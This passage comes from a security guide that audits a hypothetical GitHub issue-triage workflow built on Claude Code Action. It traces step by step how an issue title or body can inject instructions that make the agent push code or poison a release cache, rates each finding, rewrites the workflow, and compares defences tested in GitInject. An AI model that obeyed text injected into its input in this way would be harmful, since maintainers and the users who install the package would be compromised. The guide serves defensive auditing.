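The answer about the cache depends on the trigger. Under the rule GitHub introduced in June 2026, only the nightly run can write to the default branch's cache. An auditor who checked only the `issues` trigger would wrongly conclude that GitHub had closed this route.

### Tracing the paths

The traces below follow the format that Trail of Bits uses. The first path runs from an issue's title to the project's code:

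1. A stranger opens an issue. Its title contains a request to change a file and push the change, presented as part of the triage task.
2. GitHub inserts the title into the prompt, and the asterisk in `allowed_non_write_users` lets the action run for a stranger.
3. Claude follows the request and runs shell commands. This happens only at runtime, so the workflow file can't show whether the model would refuse.
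4. `git push` uses the login that checkout left on the runner, and `contents: write` permits the change.
5. The project's default branch now contains code the stranger chose.

A branch protection rule could block the push in step 4. The same permission covers tags and releases, so the auditor would have to check the rules for those before lowering the severity.

The second path starts with the nightly run:

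1. A stranger opens an issue shortly before 1 AM UTC, with the request in its body.
2. The schedule starts the job, and Claude reads the newest open issue. No check on the caller would help, because no stranger started this run.
3. Claude runs the stranger's commands, which force the genuine entries out of the cache and save altered dependencies under the release's key.
4. The next release restores those dependencies and runs them in a job that has the npm token.
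5. The stranger can publish a version of the package to everyone who installs it.

The second path resembles the one that Khan described for Cline.

### How serious is each finding?

Trail of Bits bases severity on six factors: how open the trigger is to outsiders, how dangerous the tools and sandbox settings are, how many users the caller check allows, how directly outside text reaches the model, what permissions and secrets the job has, and whether it runs in a privileged context.

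| Finding | Severity | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A title can make Claude push code | High | All six factors raise it |
| An issue can reach a release through the nightly run | High | The release job can publish to every user |
| Claude's answer can relabel any issue | Low | Labels in this project only sort issues |
| The job runs actions named by tag | Medium | An attacker would first have to take over an action from GitHub or Anthropic |

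Following the factors mechanically would rate the nightly path too low. Outsiders can't trigger the workflow directly, and Trail of Bits rates text that arrives in several steps below text placed directly in the prompt. Neither fact makes the attack much harder here, since anyone can open an issue and wait for the 1 AM run. Trail of Bits treats severity as a judgement about context, so an auditor can rate this path High as long as the report explains why.

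The labelling finding would be at least Medium if one of the project's labels meant "safe to review". The quick check for model output that runs as code would also raise a false alarm on this step, because the script contains `$()`. The shell runs only `jq` there and treats Claude's answer as data.

The Medium rating for tags is also a judgement, because pinning isn't among the patterns Trail of Bits checks. A stolen tag would give an attacker the same credentials as a malicious title, but a stranger can't move a tag in GitHub's or Anthropic's repository by opening an issue.

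Trail of Bits treats `Bash(*)` and an asterisk in a user list as settings that make an existing injection path worse, not as paths themselves. If no outside text reaches the model, it rates either setting only Low or Info. For example, if a maintainer starts a job by hand and Claude uses an unrestricted shell to tidy the project's own documentation, the shell is worth restricting, but an outsider has no way to use it.

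This rule sensibly keeps a report from filling with alarming settings that nobody can exploit. But it is only as reliable as the search for outside text, so an auditor should also rule out planted instruction files before giving a weak setting a low rating.

### Rewriting the workflow

The maintainers should disable the old workflow at once, because the rewrite may take a day and a stranger needs only a few minutes. The new version gives the model no tools and moves the change to the issue into a second job:

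```yaml
name: Invented issue triage, rewritten
on:
  issues: { types: [opened] }
permissions: {}
jobs:
  suggest:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions: { models: read }
    outputs:
      label: ${{ steps.model.outputs.response }}
    steps:
      - id: model
        uses: actions/ai-inference@FULL_COMMIT_HASH
        with:
          system-prompt: Reply with only bug, question or documentation.
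          prompt: ${{ github.event.issue.title }}
  apply:
    needs: suggest
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions: { issues: write }
    steps:
      - env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
          GH_REPO: ${{ github.repository }}
          ISSUE: ${{ github.event.issue.number }}
          LABEL: ${{ needs.suggest.outputs.label }}
        run: |
          case "$LABEL" in
            bug|question|documentation)
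              gh issue edit "$ISSUE" --add-label "$LABEL" ;;
            *) exit 1 ;;
          esac
```

`FULL_COMMIT_HASH` stands for the hash of a reviewed version. The workflow no longer runs nightly. If a run fails, a maintainer can rerun it from GitHub's Actions page.

The auditor then goes through the questions again. Any stranger can still start the job, and the title still goes straight into the prompt. A stranger may well get the model to return something other than the intended output. But the model has no tools, and its job has no stored secrets and no checked-out code. The job's token only allows calls to GitHub's models.

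The second job has a token that can change issues, but it runs only the maintainers' script. That script accepts three labels and takes the issue number from GitHub, so a successful attack gives the stranger's own issue the wrong label. The workflow has no caching step, and its only trigger starts runs that can't write to the default branch's cache. The hash fixes the action's code, but the model that the action uses can still change.

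Injection is now a Low finding at most. Strangers can still use up the project's model allowance by opening many issues, so the maintainers should know what happens when it runs out.

A scanner may keep flagging this workflow. Wang and colleagues designed TaintAWI to recognize checks on the caller, but the fixed list of labels checks the value. The Trail of Bits method would also flag the title in the prompt. In both cases the auditor should record the alert and the reason for accepting it, so the next person doesn't have to work it out again.

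The rewrite also needs a live test, in which someone with an outside account opens an issue asking for a fourth label. The `apply` job should fail without changing anything. The script rejects even "Bug" with a capital letter or "bug." with a full stop, so the maintainers should expect a few failed runs on legitimate issues. Adding the issue's body to the prompt would probably improve the labels without changing the worst outcome.

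Some triage tasks need an agent, such as searching the code for the cause of a bug. GitHub builds the same split between reading and writing into its Agentic Workflows, but maintainers still have to limit what the agent can read, as the GitLost test by Levi and colleagues showed.

### Which fixes to make first

Maintainers can't always rewrite a workflow completely, so they need to know which smaller changes help most. Isbarov and colleagues tested several of these changes in GitInject, using nine attacks delivered by pull request and five ordinary review tasks. They ran each attack and task five times against each set of defences.

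| Defence | Attacks that still worked, of 9 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| `persist-credentials: false` | 6 | 5 |
| Restricting the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Removing `.md` files before the review | 3 | 4 |
| The three measures above together | 2 | 4 |
| Running only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| All four measures | 0 | 3 |
| Advisory-only permissions | 9 | 4 |

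Setting `persist-credentials: false` comes first because it takes one line and had no drawbacks in these tests. Of the measures that still let strangers get a review, removing `.md` files prevented the most attacks, because it deleted planted instruction files such as CLAUDE.md before the agent could load them.

The lists of surviving attacks also show how the measures overlap. Removing `.md` files stopped all six attacks that used an instruction file, and the checkout setting stopped the one remaining token theft, whose request was in the pull request's description. Those two changes should therefore leave the same two attacks as all three measures together, although the researchers didn't test the pair alone.

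Restricting tools is still worthwhile, because the filter covers only one type of file. If a planted file gets past the filter, an agent without a shell can do less with it. The researchers say the task lost to tool restriction needed a shell.

The filter removes too much for a project that wants its documentation reviewed. Maintainers can get much of the same protection by removing only the files that their client loads as instructions, but they then have to update the list of files whenever the client changes.

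With the three measures in place, an outsider could still mislead the reviewer through the pull request's description or run up the model bill. Running the workflow only for trusted authors stopped both, but everyone else lost automatic review.

Advisory-only permissions let the agent comment on a pull request but not merge it. All nine attacks still worked. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent leaked a credential, missed the planted flaw or ran up the bill, none of which requires permission to merge. Maintainers should still withhold that permission to prevent harmful merges, which the nine attacks didn't test, but they shouldn't count this as protection for the review itself.

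### Why zero successful attacks doesn't mean safe

Isbarov and colleagues acknowledge that the filter for trusted authors scored zero because they chose nine attacks that all came from outside the trusted list. If a maintainer had already merged a hostile instruction file, the agent would load it while reviewing a trusted author's work.

The test also left out both of GitInject's issue attacks, so the table can't be used to rank fixes for a triage workflow like the invented one. Based on the traced paths, the maintainers of that workflow would first stop the release from restoring the cache, then remove the shell and `contents: write`, and then check the label.

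Repeating a test adds little when a defence prevents the job from starting. But when the job runs and the outcome depends on the model's behaviour, five runs are too few to rule out later successes. When no attacks succeed in a test, an auditor should therefore check whether something outside the model blocked them.

### A reviewer that has to serve strangers

Suppose the same hypothetical project needs an AI review of every pull request, including those from unknown contributors. It can't use the filter for trusted authors, and if the model's key is a repository secret, a `pull_request` run from a fork won't have access to it.

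Maintainers who use GitHub Agentic Workflows still face this choice. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* explains that pull request workflows refuse forks by default. Maintainers can admit particular forks by name or open the workflow to all of them, which GitHub advises doing with caution.

A cautious design for this project would work as follows:

1. The workflow runs on `pull_request_target`, and the maintainers exempt this one file from GitHub's default block.
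2. It never checks out the contributor's code. A script fetches the diff as text and cuts it to a fixed length.
3. A plain model call with no tools reads the diff and returns a review.
4. A separate job posts the review as a comment, under a heading that identifies it as automatic.

In this design, no client loads instruction files. If the contributor adds a CLAUDE.md, it reaches the model only as added lines in the diff. The model also has no tool for reading the job's credentials. However, the review is shallower because the model can't look up the functions that the changed lines call.

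Two risks remain, matching the two attacks left over in GitInject. A stranger can still use up the model budget by opening many pull requests, or cause the model to miss a flaw. No permission setting prevents a misleading review, because the model has to read the contribution to review it.

The harm a misleading review can do depends on how the maintainers use it. If a person reads every change before merging, the review can waste time but can't approve anything, and a Low rating is reasonable. If maintainers merge small changes whenever the AI reviewer flags no problems, the rating should be High, because a stranger could get code into the project.

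The auditor should also check whether the repository lets workflows approve pull requests. Houwing notes that workflows could originally do this, and that their approvals satisfied rules that required one. GitHub added a setting in 2022 to prevent this but left approval by workflows allowed by default. A project that requires one approval should disallow approval by workflows, or an automated review might count as the required one.

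Maintainers who can accept a delay can get stronger protection by reviewing each pull request before the model runs. The approval has to apply to the exact code the maintainer saw. OWASP suggests an approving comment that includes the full commit hash, so the workflow ignores anything the contributor pushes afterwards. For projects that use GitHub's own approval setting with `pull_request`, OWASP recommends requiring approval for all outside contributors. If the setting covers only first-time contributors, an attacker can get a typo fix accepted and then send a hostile change.

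The safety of approval by label depends on the action's code as well as on the maintainer. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a flaw in version 1.0.185 of Anthropic's action. When a maintainer approved a run by adding a label, the action should have kept text written after the approval out of the prompt. Instead, it could set the cutoff by a later event from a less privileged user, which let newer text in. Anthropic rated the flaw High (7.5).

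### When to audit again

A change to a workflow file is the obvious reason for a new audit, and maintainers can require a review of everything in `.github/workflows`. Changes to instruction files, lockfiles and scripts that the workflow calls need the same audit and review. OWASP recommends running scanners on every relevant pull request and also on a schedule, since new scanner versions may find faults that earlier ones missed.

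The triage workflow's exposure can also change even if nobody edits it. If a colleague adds caching to the release workflow, a harmless triage job may gain a route to publishing. A new organization secret, a broader default token, a newly installed app or a move to self-hosted runners can have a similar effect. The maintainers should therefore repeat the questions about credentials and caches whenever they change the release process or the repository's settings.

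Updates to the agent's client can also change the verdict. Microsoft found that Claude Code Action could remove secrets from the environment of shell commands while the separate `Read` tool could still open a system file containing the Anthropic key. Anthropic blocked this in Claude Code 2.1.128. Before that fix, an auditor who tested only the shell would have wrongly recorded the key as protected. A project that pinned an older client would still be exposed.

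The checkout action's block on fork code doesn't protect every project. In July 2026 GitHub planned to extend it to older supported versions of the action. Workflows that follow a tag such as `v4` would get it automatically, but those pinned to a hash or an exact version would have to upgrade, so a project that had followed the advice on pinning could miss it. The block also doesn't cover workflows started by `issue_comment`, so a maintainer who switches a reviewer to that trigger loses that protection.

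The maintainers won't get an alert when a model alias starts pointing at a new model, so they also need to audit on a fixed schedule. That might be every three months for a job that can affect a release and once a year for one that can only choose between three labels.
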